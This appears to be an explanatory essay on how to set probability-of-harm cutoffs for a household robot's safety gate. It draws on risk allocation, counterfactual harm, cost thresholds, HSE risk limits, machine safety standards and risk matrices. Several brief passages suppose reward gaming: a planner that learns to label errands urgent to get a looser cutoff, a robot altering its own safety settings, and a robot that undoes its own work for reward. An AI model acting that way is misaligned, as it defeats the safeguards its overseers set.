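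The daily figure needs scrutiny too, because the risk accumulates. A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per day gives a 31 percent chance of at least one harm over a year, if the days are independent.

### Spending the budget unevenly

Dividing the permitted risk equally is easy to compute but wastes most of it. Ono and colleagues explain why with the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. The driver keeps a wide margin on straights, where driving close to the wall saves no time, and takes most of the permitted risk at corners, where a narrow margin shortens the route. The researchers call this risk allocation. The planner chooses the individual limits δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub> and so on together with the route, keeping the sum of the limits within the total.

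They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to get around an obstacle in ten time steps, with a total limit of one percent. Across 100 random obstacle positions, dividing the limit equally among the steps led to an actual failure probability of only 0.0219 percent, because the steps far from the obstacle left their shares unused. Optimising the shares raised it to 0.96 percent and reduced the control effort by about eight percent, but planning took 55 seconds on average instead of less than half a second. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) also reports, with a limit of three percent, that equal shares left the true risk far below the limit and optimised shares brought it close.

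The total risk allowed can also change the route. In a simulated room, the planner by Ono and colleagues went through a narrow gap between a wall and an obstacle when it was allowed a ten percent risk. When it was allowed only one percent, it took a longer route, which tripled the value of its cost function.

In the household with 50 actions a day, 45 routine ones might each be allowed a risk of one in a million. That leaves about 1 in 5,200 for each of the other five, nearly ten times an equal share. The tea trip, at nine percent, would still be far over its limit. Uneven shares can also concentrate the risk on one person. If the five actions all take place near the toddler, the toddler bears almost all the risk that the household accepted as a group. A separate limit for each person would prevent this but make the robot less useful.

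A planner that keeps revising its plan can also exceed the risk limit for the whole task. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, consider a planner that looks *N* steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. If the limit is α for a task of *T* steps, allowing each plan a proportional share of α*N*/*T* doesn't guarantee that the total stays within α. The planner can use the whole share on the first step, carry it out, and start the next plan with a full share. After *T* steps, the total risk may reach α*N*, which is *N* times the limit. With a ten-step horizon, a limit of 1 in 1,000 could therefore allow a risk of 1 in 100.

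Huang and colleagues solve this with a running balance of allowed risk. Their planner subtracts each action's risk from the balance, which can also refill at a steady rate. If no plan fits within the balance, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. They tested the method in driving simulations and demonstrated it on a heavy truck. A household robot with such a balance would no longer have a fixed cutoff, since the risk allowed for its next action would depend on what it had done earlier that day. It might also use up its balance during the day and then fail to bring someone their medicine.

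### Why the length of a step matters

A per-step limit has no definite meaning unless the length of a step is specified. At 0.01 percent per step, a thirty-second trip can carry a risk of up to 0.3 percent if each step lasts a second, but up to about 3 percent if each step lasts a tenth of a second. A software update that made the checks ten times as frequent would therefore allow about ten times as much risk per trip unless someone also lowered the limit.

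Fixing the budget for the whole trip avoids this, but adding up the risk of each step can then overstate the total. Suppose a robot moves slowly past a pillar whose exact position is the only uncertainty. At any instant near the pillar, the chance of overlap is one percent. Ten checks add up to ten percent and a hundred add up to 100 percent, because neighbouring checks count the same collision again. The true chance of a collision is hardly more than one percent. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling [with Appendices]* (2020) describes this double-counting, and *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) found that the sum, known as the union bound, quickly reached its useless maximum of 1 as the steps became shorter. Paiola and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives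 an estimate that also approaches 1, so with fine enough steps every path would look like a certain collision.

Long time steps cause the opposite error. In *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022), estimates with few time steps were lower than the risk measured in repeated simulations. One path from the planner by Ono and colleagues appears to cut across an obstacle, because the planner checked the vehicle's position only at fixed moments, not between them. A gate that checked the tea trip only at the counter and the sofa would miss a toddler halfway between them.

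### When every option is dangerous

So far, the cutoff has been absolute, in that it applies the same number whatever else the robot could do. A shield can also use a relative cutoff, which compares each action with the safest one available. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, sets out both with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{absolute: } P(\text{safe} \mid s, a) \ge \lambda \qquad \text{relative: } P(\text{safe} \mid s, a) \ge \lambda \cdot \max_b P(\text{safe} \mid s, b)$$

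Here *b* ranges over all actions available in situation *s*, and "safe" means the robot avoids a bad state for a set number of steps. The probability assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible after the action in question, so it understates the risk if the planner is less careful afterward.

In his example, the best available action is 75 percent safe and λ is 0.6. The absolute rule allows actions that are at least 60 percent safe, while the relative rule allows those that are at least 0.6 × 75 = 45 percent safe. The absolute rule is stricter, since any action that passes it always passes the relative rule too.

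*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the relative approach in a slightly different form, which compares probabilities of harm instead of safety. Its rule admits an action if the action's probability of harm, multiplied by the parameter, is no greater than the safest action's probability of harm. This difference changes the results a great deal. The table shows the highest probability of harm that each rule permits when the parameter is 0.6.

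| Harm from the safest action | Absolute rule | Relative rule, comparing safety | Relative rule, comparing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 40.6% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 40% | 55% | 41.7% |
| 50% | Nothing passes | 70% | 83.3% |

Comparing harm is by far the strictest rule when a nearly harmless action is available, and the most lenient when every action is dangerous. Both relative rules permit more harm as the situation gets worse, which is hard to defend if the robot's own earlier choices made it worse. Cano Córdoba considers it an advantage that the absolute rule stays strict in critical situations. Jansen and colleagues argue for a relative rule because sometimes every action is risky but one is still clearly safer than the rest.

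An absolute limit needs a fallback for cases where no action meets it. Suppose the robot is already holding the mug when the toddler grabs its arm. The chance of a burn is 20 percent if the robot keeps walking, 15 percent if it puts the mug on the nearest shelf, and 30 percent if it stands still. None of these meets a 10 percent limit, and if the robot stops whenever an action is blocked, it takes the most dangerous option. A relative rule with λ = 0.9 instead requires an action's chance of avoiding a burn to be at least 0.9 times that of the safest action. The minimum is therefore 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 percent, which permits walking on and putting the mug down but rules out standing still.

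When no action passes the absolute rule, Cano Córdoba's fallback is to take the safest one, which here means using the shelf. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions within a set margin of the best one. Either fallback works only if the gate treats standing still as an action with its own risk.

### Compared with doing nothing

The same reasoning applies before the robot picks up the mug. Suppose that without the robot, the parent would carry the tea while holding the toddler, and the toddler gets burned on 12 percent of such trips. A five percent cutoff would block the robot's trip, which has a nine percent risk, and leave the family with the 12 percent risk. This is the argument for measuring the robot's risk against what would happen if it did nothing.

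In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formalize the comparison by measuring harm as how much worse off an action leaves a person than a default action would have. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have an 80 percent recovery rate, but only the second kills patients who would have recovered untreated. These are 10 percent of all patients, or half of those it kills.

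The measure splits the tea trip in a similar way. If the robot's accidents and the parent's are independent, the robot burns a toddler whom the parent would not have burned on 0.09 × 0.88 = 7.9 percent of trips. It spares a toddler whom the parent would have burned on 0.12 × 0.91 = 10.9 percent. The robot is therefore safer by the difference, three percentage points. A gate could limit the net change, and the trip would pass at any cutoff, or it could limit the harm alone, and the trip would fail at a cutoff of five percent.

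The right choice between these depends on whether causing a burn is worse than allowing one. Richens and colleagues hold that a death caused by the doctor differs ethically from one caused by the disease, and they let a designer weight harm more heavily than benefit. Parents may reasonably feel the same about a machine that scalds their child, even if it has fewer accidents than they do. But this distinction can also hide harm. The truck planner by Huang and colleagues counts a stationary vehicle as safe by definition, so a truck that stopped on a level crossing would use none of its risk budget.

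The other objection is that the baseline is an estimate. When the robot carries the tea, nobody observes what would have happened had the parent carried it. If the true figure for the parent is six percent instead of 12, the robot, at nine percent, makes the home more dangerous. The split between harm and benefit is even less certain, because it depends on whether the two would have had accidents on the same trips. Even if nine percent for the robot and 12 percent for the parent are both correct, the harm caused by the robot could be anywhere from zero to nine percent. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that outcome data alone cannot settle this and that the calculation needs a causal model.

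"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) distinguish between doing nothing from the start of a task and doing nothing since the previous step, and point out that neither is always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. In the tea example, doing nothing from the start means the mug never left the counter. Doing nothing since the previous step may mean standing beside the toddler with a hot mug, which would make almost any other action look safe by comparison.

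Under the step-by-step baseline, the robot can also avoid a penalty for its own mistakes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that this baseline carries no penalty for effects that would also follow from doing nothing. If the robot has just left the mug at the edge of a low table, a burn in the next minute is part of the baseline, and the robot is not penalized for walking away. A baseline of inaction from the start would count that burn against the robot, but it can encourage the robot to undo its own work. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot earns its reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt because that is where it would have been.

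The default can be something other than inaction. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) leaves the default as an input to its definition and acknowledges that the verdict depends heavily on it. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging negligence. For the tea, standard practice might be a careful adult waiting until the toddler is out of the room, with a one percent chance of a burn. The robot's chance of causing a burn is eight percentage points higher than that, though three points lower than that of the parent with the toddler on one arm.

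## What would justify a particular cutoff

Once a designer has settled which event the estimate describes and over what period, they can choose the cutoff by weighing the consequences of mistakes, adopting a limit on risk that a society already applies, tuning on test data, or following convention. The published robot gates mostly rely on tuning or default settings, which would be hard to defend if a robot injured someone.

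### The price inside the percentage

Suppose a harmless success is worth *B*, an action that does harm costs *H*, and a refusal is worth nothing. If the probability of harm is *p*, running the action is worth, on average,

$$(1-p)\,B - p\,H$$

The robot should run the action only if this is above zero, which means

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

A ten percent cutoff therefore assumes that the harm is nine times as bad as a success is good (*H* = 9*B*), which is hard to believe of a burn. If getting the tea has a value of 1 and a burn is a harm of 5,000, the cutoff is 1/5,001, or about 0.02 percent. If a bump from a cushion is a harm of 0.5, the cutoff is 1/1.5, or about 67 percent. The tea trip's nine percent risk is about 450 times its cutoff, while the cushion's 12 percent risk is well under its cutoff.

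The figure of 5,000 is invented, and parents would disagree about it, but the decision hardly depends on it. If a toddler's burn is 500 times as bad as a cup of tea is good, the cutoff is 0.2 percent. If it is 50,000 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.002 percent. Someone would have to believe the burn is only about ten times as bad to approve the tea at a nine percent risk.

The reasoning comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to decide when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues define *B* as the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and *H* as the harm it does to a patient who does not. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above *H*/(*B* + *H*). If harm is nine times benefit, that probability must be above 90 percent, so the chance of treating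 a patient without the disease is below 10 percent. The doctor's threshold is the robot's cutoff expressed as a probability of success.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same reasoning to programs that sort cases into two classes. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost much more than a lost sale. Elkan also shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best decision unchanged. A designer can therefore decide how many successful errands would make up for one burn, without putting a sum of money on either.

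But he warns against measuring losses from different starting points. Suppose a designer gives the robot 1 point for delivering the tea and also subtracts 1 point for each needless refusal. This counts the same cup of tea twice, and if harm subtracts 9 points, the cutoff rises from 10 percent to 2/11, or about 18 percent.

The loss assigned to a harm must also be for the same event whose probability the estimator predicts. If a burn has a loss of 5,000 and half of all spills near the toddler cause one, a spill has an average loss of 2,500. A designer who combined that 2,500 with the probability of a burn would be counting twice the chance that a spill causes no burn, which would double the cutoff.

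The assumption that a refusal is worth nothing can also be wrong. If the parent would carry the tea instead, at the 12 percent risk assumed earlier, refusing is worth *B* − 0.12(*B* + *H*), and running the action is worth *B* − *p*(*B* + *H*). The cutoff is then 12 percent however bad a burn is, provided that a burn by the robot is no worse than a burn by the parent.

### When asking is possible

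Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derive two cutoffs, one between doing nothing and testing and another between testing and treating without a test. A robot that can ask a person before acting also needs two cutoffs, one between acting and asking and another between asking and not acting.

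Suppose that asking reduces the value of the outcome by *k* and that the person always knows whether the action would do harm. The robot then gets the benefit of every harmless action and avoids every harmful one, so asking is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *k*. Asking is better than acting without asking if *p* is above *k*/*H*, and better than refusing if *p* is below 1 − *k*/*B*. With *B* = 1, *H* = 9 and *k* = 0.1, the robot should ask whenever the risk is between about 1 and 90 percent. The same values of *B* and *H* justify a ten percent cutoff for a robot that cannot ask, but this robot should ask whether the risk is just below or just above ten percent.

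Real people answer less reliably, and a parent who gets 40 questions a day will start to approve them without reading them. Both problems narrow the range in which asking is worthwhile. They also make *k* hard to set, since each question makes the next one more annoying.

### Who sets the price

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) gave each rule for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot a weight: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking while a person is speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for not injuring people or letting them be injured. When the robot cannot follow every rule, it suspends some of them, incurring a penalty proportional to their weights. If *B* were 1 and *H* were 40,000, the cutoff would be 0.0025 percent. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and a stubbed toe breaks the injury rule just as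 a fatal fall does. But because the weights are explicit, critics can argue for different ones.

The people affected may weigh harm differently than the designer does. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this to the medical formula, so that a patient who minds a treatment's side effects twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting the treatment. They also report that doctors have not widely used the original formula because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. The formula may leave out something that matters to doctors and patients, or practice may be wrong. The same doubt would arise if a household robot's cutoff came from the formula and the family found the robot's behaviour absurd.

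### Limits on tolerable risk

Another approach is to ask how much risk a society already tolerates. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guidelines on tolerable risk after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, had recommended the guidelines in 1986. He held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

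HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are ruled out whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional circumstances. Tolerable risks are those people accept in return for a benefit, as long as they are kept as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that the regulator does not usually require further action to reduce them. For an individual's risk of death, HSE sets the boundaries as follows.

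| Boundary | Risk of death per year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for members of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in a million |

HSE treats these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction workers, for example, had an annual risk of death of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. The upper limits were meant for the activities hardest to control, so barely meeting them is a poor safety result for a product.

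If a robot performs 50 actions a day, the public limit allows about 5 deaths per billion actions, and the broadly acceptable level allows about 5 per 100 billion. A ten percent chance of death per action would be about 18 million times the public limit. But HSE's figures cover only deaths, and few of the events that a household gate is meant to predict are deaths. If one toddler burn in 100,000 is fatal, a limit set at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year would permit ten burns a year to the same child. Burns therefore need a separate limit, which HSE does not provide.

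It is also doubtful that the public limit applies to a tea-carrying robot. HSE intends it for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", such as the neighbours of a power station, whereas the robot serves one household. HSE lists personal convenience among the benefits for which people tolerate risk, but a risk taken for convenience still has to be as low as reasonably practicable. So if the parent could pick up the toddler in ten seconds, the robot should ask them to, however low it estimates the risk to be.

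A low risk to each individual can still add up to an unacceptable total. If a million homes each have a robot and one toddler, and each toddler has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by the robot, one toddler will die each year on average. HSE recognises this problem, and also notes that society may object to quite low risks that fall unfairly on the young or the elderly.

These limits are more useful for judging a fleet of robots than for approving a single action, because no gate could check a figure of 5 in a billion before letting a robot pick up a mug. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk to one person per home is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 household-years without a death. A manufacturer with 30,000 robots in use could gather that evidence in a year, but only by exposing families to the risk first.

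Companies often use HSE's figures in their own risk assessments. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often misapply them. A robot maker who divided the public limit by the number of actions and called the result safe would be treating an upper limit as a target.

### What machine safety levels measure

Machine builders already work with very low failure rates, which may seem to offer a ready-made standard for a gate. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that protect people. It gives each safety function, such as stopping a blade when someone opens a guard, a performance level from a to e. The level reflects how rarely the function fails dangerously. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* lists the ranges, shown here with the equivalent time between failures.

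| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

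These are rates. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), the 2023 edition of the standard renamed the measure from a probability per hour to an average frequency without changing its technical meaning.

The required level depends on the danger. IFA (2017), the insurers' research institute, describes a method in which the designer asks whether the injury would be slight or irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could avoid it. If a safety function protected a toddler from a scarring scald on one short trip a day, and the toddler had little chance of avoiding it, the answers would lead to level d. A slight bump that was easy to dodge, with equally rare exposure, would lead to level a. The designer answers these questions once for each safety function, not each time the machine moves.

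At level d, a safety function has at most one dangerous failure per million hours, or one per 120 million thirty-second trips. This rate and a ten percent cutoff count different events, so it is meaningless to call the cutoff 12 million times laxer. A gate can fail without hurting anyone if the planner proposes only safe actions until someone repairs it. Burns can also happen when the gate works, because it is designed to approve the tea at nine percent. Raising the gate to level e would make it more reliable, but a ten percent cutoff would still be lax.

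A performance level also gives little assurance that the estimate is accurate. The camera and computer may work correctly while the software mistakes a toddler for a large doll. DGUV points out that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

### What the current robot rules require

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, uses performance levels and limits on contact. Its previous edition required level d for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition lists a default level for each function, such as c for an emergency stop and d for keeping the robot to a reduced speed of up to 250 millimetres per second. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. According to iTeh Standards, the standard excludes service robots and household consumer products, so it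 would not cover the robot with the tea.

ISO 13482, which covers service robots for personal and professional use, is the closer match. A new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in June 2026. The draft's summary mentions conditions for physical contact and the reliability of safety functions, but no limit on the probability of harm per action.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines risk much as ISO 12100 does. Manufacturers must assess the risks, eliminate hazards where they can and minimise what remains. The regulation leaves the acceptable probability to that assessment. It does require the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may later alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the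 machine is learning.

A manufacturer therefore cannot cite any of these rules as the source of a ten percent cutoff. Under the European regulation, it would have to justify the figure in its own risk assessment.

### Tuning and convention

Tuning means trying several cutoffs on recorded or simulated cases and keeping the one that does best. Someone first has to decide what "best" means. If the aim is to make the fewest mistakes, a burn counts the same as a needless refusal, and the best cutoff is 50 percent, provided the probabilities are accurate. If the aim is to minimise the total loss from mistakes, the designer needs *B* and *H* again.

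Tuning is more useful for correcting an estimator whose probabilities are inaccurate. Elkan describes classifiers that rank cases well but give probabilities too close to zero or one. If the costs imply a cutoff of 0.02 percent, test data may show that actions the estimator rates at 0.001 percent actually cause harm 0.02 percent of the time. The designer would then set the gate at 0.001 percent, using the data only to convert the cutoff that the costs justify to the estimator's scale.

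People sometimes choose a cutoff by convention, because others already use it. The popular programming library scikit-learn has a default cutoff of 0.5, which its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal". In medicine, many guidelines for patients who have had a blood clot classify a five-year risk of recurrence above 30 percent as high and one of 3 percent or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated those figures.

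A convention can be reasonable if it rests on experience. A member of the ISO 10218 committee, writing in ELE Times, defends a limit on dangerous failures per hour by comparing it with the failure rates of established designs that have duplicated channels. Factories have used such designs for years, which gives engineers a reason to trust the limit. A shared cutoff would also make it easier to compare robots and harder for a manufacturer to choose a figure to suit its product. A ten percent cutoff has no similar record of use in household robots, and round numbers are easy to copy from one paper to the next.

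### Objections to putting a price on harm

Some people would reject the cost formula, however carefully its values were chosen, because the people at risk may not have agreed to it. The toddler has not agreed to be near a robot with hot tea, and a visitor may not know that the robot has a cutoff. Parents do accept risks on a child's behalf, such as the risk of driving to the shops. But they can only consent to a risk they understand, and most would not realize from "under ten percent per action" that a daily tea trip could have a 48 percent chance of causing a burn within a week. HSE's limits suggest a partial answer for people who had no say, since the limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers.

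The formula also weighs the parent's benefit against the toddler's injury as if one person received both. A separate limit on each person's total risk could address this and still allow the robot to work. Counting only the toddler's benefit would be more drastic. The toddler gains nothing from the tea, so *B* and the cutoff would both be zero, and the robot could do nothing for anyone else that put the child at any risk, a rule few families follow.

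A deeper objection is that no amount of benefit can outweigh a duty not to harm people. In medical ethics, the principle of doing no harm forbids a doctor to kill one patient to save five. The principle is less clear when harm is only possible. Every trip with hot tea carries some risk, so a cutoff of zero would ban the tea, and any higher cutoff accepts some risk for the sake of other benefits. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* makes a similar point about life in general, that people must balance safety against the benefits they would otherwise give up.

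Defenders of the duty can reply that a ceiling does not weigh harm against benefit. Someone who forbids risks above ten percent has not said that a nine percent risk is worthwhile. This reply is fair if the robot must also take every reasonable precaution below the ceiling. It fails if a gate lets every action below ten percent run, because the ceiling then also serves as permission. Even with a true ceiling, someone has to choose the number, and choosing ten percent over 0.02 percent means accepting more burns in return for more help.

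HSE found that no single principle was enough. Giving everyone equal protection tends to produce decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories. HSE therefore sets a fixed upper limit on risk, weighs costs below it, and requires good practice throughout. A robot gate could similarly combine a maximum risk for each person, a lower cutoff based on costs, and precautions, such as moving the toddler, that apply whatever the estimated risk.

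### One cutoff or several

A single cutoff can suit every task only by coincidence, because the formula gives a new one whenever *B* or *H* changes. Elkan illustrates this with a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. The bank earns two percent of the amount if it approves a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent but costs it $20 if the payment was legitimate. With these figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 40 percent, and a $1,000 payment only if it is below about 4 percent.

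The same holds in the home. The table adds an urgent errand to the tea and the cushion, with benefits measured against refusal.

| Action | Benefit | Cost of harm | Cutoff from costs | Estimated risk | Average value if run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the cushion | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 12% | 0.82 |
| Carry tea past the toddler | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% | 9% | −449 |
| Rush an inhaler to someone, perhaps knocking the toddler over | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 15% | 275 |

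A flat ten percent cutoff gets all three wrong. Making the tea trip once loses as much, on average, as refusing the cushion about 550 times. A flat cutoff of 0.02 percent would stop the tea trip but would also keep the inhaler from someone struggling to breathe.

A single cutoff has the advantage that people can predict and check it. A varying cutoff requires the robot to judge what kind of task it has, which creates another way to fail. If the software mistakes the tea for cold water, it may apply a cutoff meant for spills on the carpet. A planner rewarded for finishing errands may learn to label them urgent, and an impatient user can do the same. The European rule on changing safety settings also makes it risky to let a robot adjust its own cutoff during use.

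Setting a short list of cutoffs before the robot leaves the factory avoids most of these problems. The manufacturer could set one for trivial harm, one for injuries that heal and one for lasting injuries, and publish the cost ratio behind each. An unrecognised task would get the strictest cutoff. The robot could use a looser cutoff in an emergency only with evidence that its planner cannot supply by itself, such as a request from a person the household has named in advance. ISO 10218 already has a similar system for industrial robots. Its default levels vary by function, and a designer can change them only by documenting the reasons.

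Each group would still contain harms of different severity. A cutoff for injuries that heal would treat a graze and a broken arm alike, although the broken arm might be a hundred times worse. Using more groups would reduce this error but give the robot more chances to put an action in the wrong group.

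## Fixed cutoffs and risk matrices

Safety engineers have long used risk matrices to sort harms by severity. A risk matrix is a table that gives a risk level, such as low, medium or high, for each combination of likelihood and severity categories. A robot gate with a single cutoff uses only likelihood.

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes how oil and gas companies build a risk matrix. They choose a grid size, most often five by five, and give each category a range, a label and a score. Then they list what could go wrong, estimate the probability and loss for each outcome, and place the outcome in a cell. Risks in green cells are acceptable, those in yellow cells need monitoring, and those in red cells require action.

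The colours in a risk matrix reflect a value judgement. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4. Each cell's printed score is 0.4 times the likelihood plus 0.6 times the severity. An unlikely catastrophe (0.8 + 2.4) and an almost certain marginal loss (2.0 + 1.2) both score 3.2, and both cells are orange. Wall found no explanation for the scores or the weights. He argues that the colours are meaningless unless the person making the decision has chosen them.

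### A flat line across every column

On a risk matrix with severity increasing to the right and likelihood increasing upward, a ten percent cutoff is a horizontal line. The gate blocks any action above the line, whatever its severity.

Expected loss, the average loss over all outcomes, behaves differently. If a harm has probability *p* and severity *H*, its expected loss is *pH*, so all the points with the same expected loss *L* lie on the curve

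$$p = \frac{L}{H}$$

The curve falls as severity rises. With the values used earlier, 0.5 for a bump and 5,000 for a burn, the cushion at 12 percent has an expected loss of 0.06 and the tea at nine percent has one of 450, which is 7,500 times as much. The curve through the cushion reaches the burn column at a probability of 0.0012 percent. (The cutoffs that come from weighing costs against benefits follow nearly the same kind of curve when harm is much larger than benefit.)

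On the grid, the tea is slightly lower than the cushion and far to its right, but the gate uses only height. Moving the line can't correct the reversed decisions, because any horizontal line low enough to stop the tea also stops the cushion.

### Ten percent in a military standard

One widely used risk matrix has a boundary at ten percent. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, describes its likelihood categories in words, and an appendix gives percentages as guidance. The table shows both the descriptions and the percentages.

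| Likelihood | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | Medium | Serious | High | High |
| Probable (1% to under 10%) | Medium | Serious | High | High |
| Occasional (0.1% to under 1%) | Low | Medium | Serious | High |
| Remote (one in a million to under 0.1%) | Low | Medium | Medium | Serious |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

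A catastrophic hazard, such as one that could kill someone, is rated High at ten percent and remains High down to 0.1 percent. The "frequent" and "probable" rows are identical, so crossing the ten percent line between them changes no risk level in any column. The standard therefore gives little support for a ten percent cutoff.

The label "frequent" lends no support either. In JPT's example from the oil industry, a probability of 10 to 20 percent counts as "seldom".

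The standard also correctly ranks the tea as a greater risk than the cushion. The cushion's bump is negligible in severity and, at 12 percent, frequent, so its risk level is Medium. A burn that left the toddler with a permanent partial disability would be critical, and at nine percent its level is High. A burn that heals is harder to classify because the categories suit workers better than toddlers. Lost work days separate marginal injuries from negligible ones, and temporary injuries count as critical only if they may put at least three people in hospital. But even if the burn were classed as marginal, its level would be Serious, one above the cushion's.

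These percentages apply to a stated exposure, which can be the whole life of a machine. If a robot makes one tea trip a day for five years, and each trip has an independent 0.01 percent chance of a burn, the chance of at least one burn is about 17 percent. The burn is therefore "frequent" over the robot's life, although the chance on each trip is only a thousandth of a ten percent cutoff.

The standard requires someone with the right authority to accept a risk before people are exposed to it, and a representative of the users must also agree if the risk is Serious or High. A High rating doesn't forbid anything by itself. A gate that allows the tea at a nine percent probability of harm lets the robot act without anyone having accepted the risk.

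### What a coloured grid can get right

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines when the colours of a risk matrix agree with the underlying numbers. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains Cox's proofs on a grid where probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and risk is their product.

Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell. A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose they meet at a severity of 0.5, with green on the left, and both cover probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6. A green point with severity 0.49 and probability 0.59 has a risk of 0.29, but a red point with severity 0.51 and probability 0.31 has a risk of only 0.16. The same problem arises at any shared edge because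 cell edges are vertical or horizontal, while curves of equal risk slope downward. A curve through the edge leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it.

The leftmost column and the bottom row also cannot contain a red cell. A curve for a small enough risk passes through every cell in both, including the green one in the corner. A red cell on this curve would contain points with less risk than some points in the green corner cell. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

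A gate that only runs or blocks actions, at one fixed probability cutoff, amounts to a risk matrix with two colours. Its blocked region borders the permitted region along the whole cutoff line and extends into the leftmost column, where the harms are trivial. Letting the gate refer some actions to a person adds a third colour. But if the robot asks only when the probability of harm is between two fixed values, say five and ten percent, it still blocks actions with a more than ten percent chance of trivial harm. The cutoffs have to vary with severity. A gate that has a number for severity can avoid the problem altogether, since it can follow the equal-risk curve exactly instead of approximating it with cells.

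Cox adds two more requirements. Betweenness requires any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one to pass through a cell of another colour, so that a small rise in both likelihood and severity does not turn green directly into red. Consistent colouring means that equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox demands it only for red and green. Together, the requirements leave just one valid three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid. The leftmost column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three are yellow. A four-by-four grid also has only one valid scheme, with four red cells at the top right.

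The military standard is weakly consistent if its dollar figures are used. The smallest High risks, such as a one percent chance of losing $1 million, have an expected loss of $10,000, while every Low risk has an expected loss below $1,000. The middle of the table is less reliable. A 90 percent chance of losing $90,000 is rated only Medium, although its expected loss of $81,000 is about eight times that of the smallest High risks.

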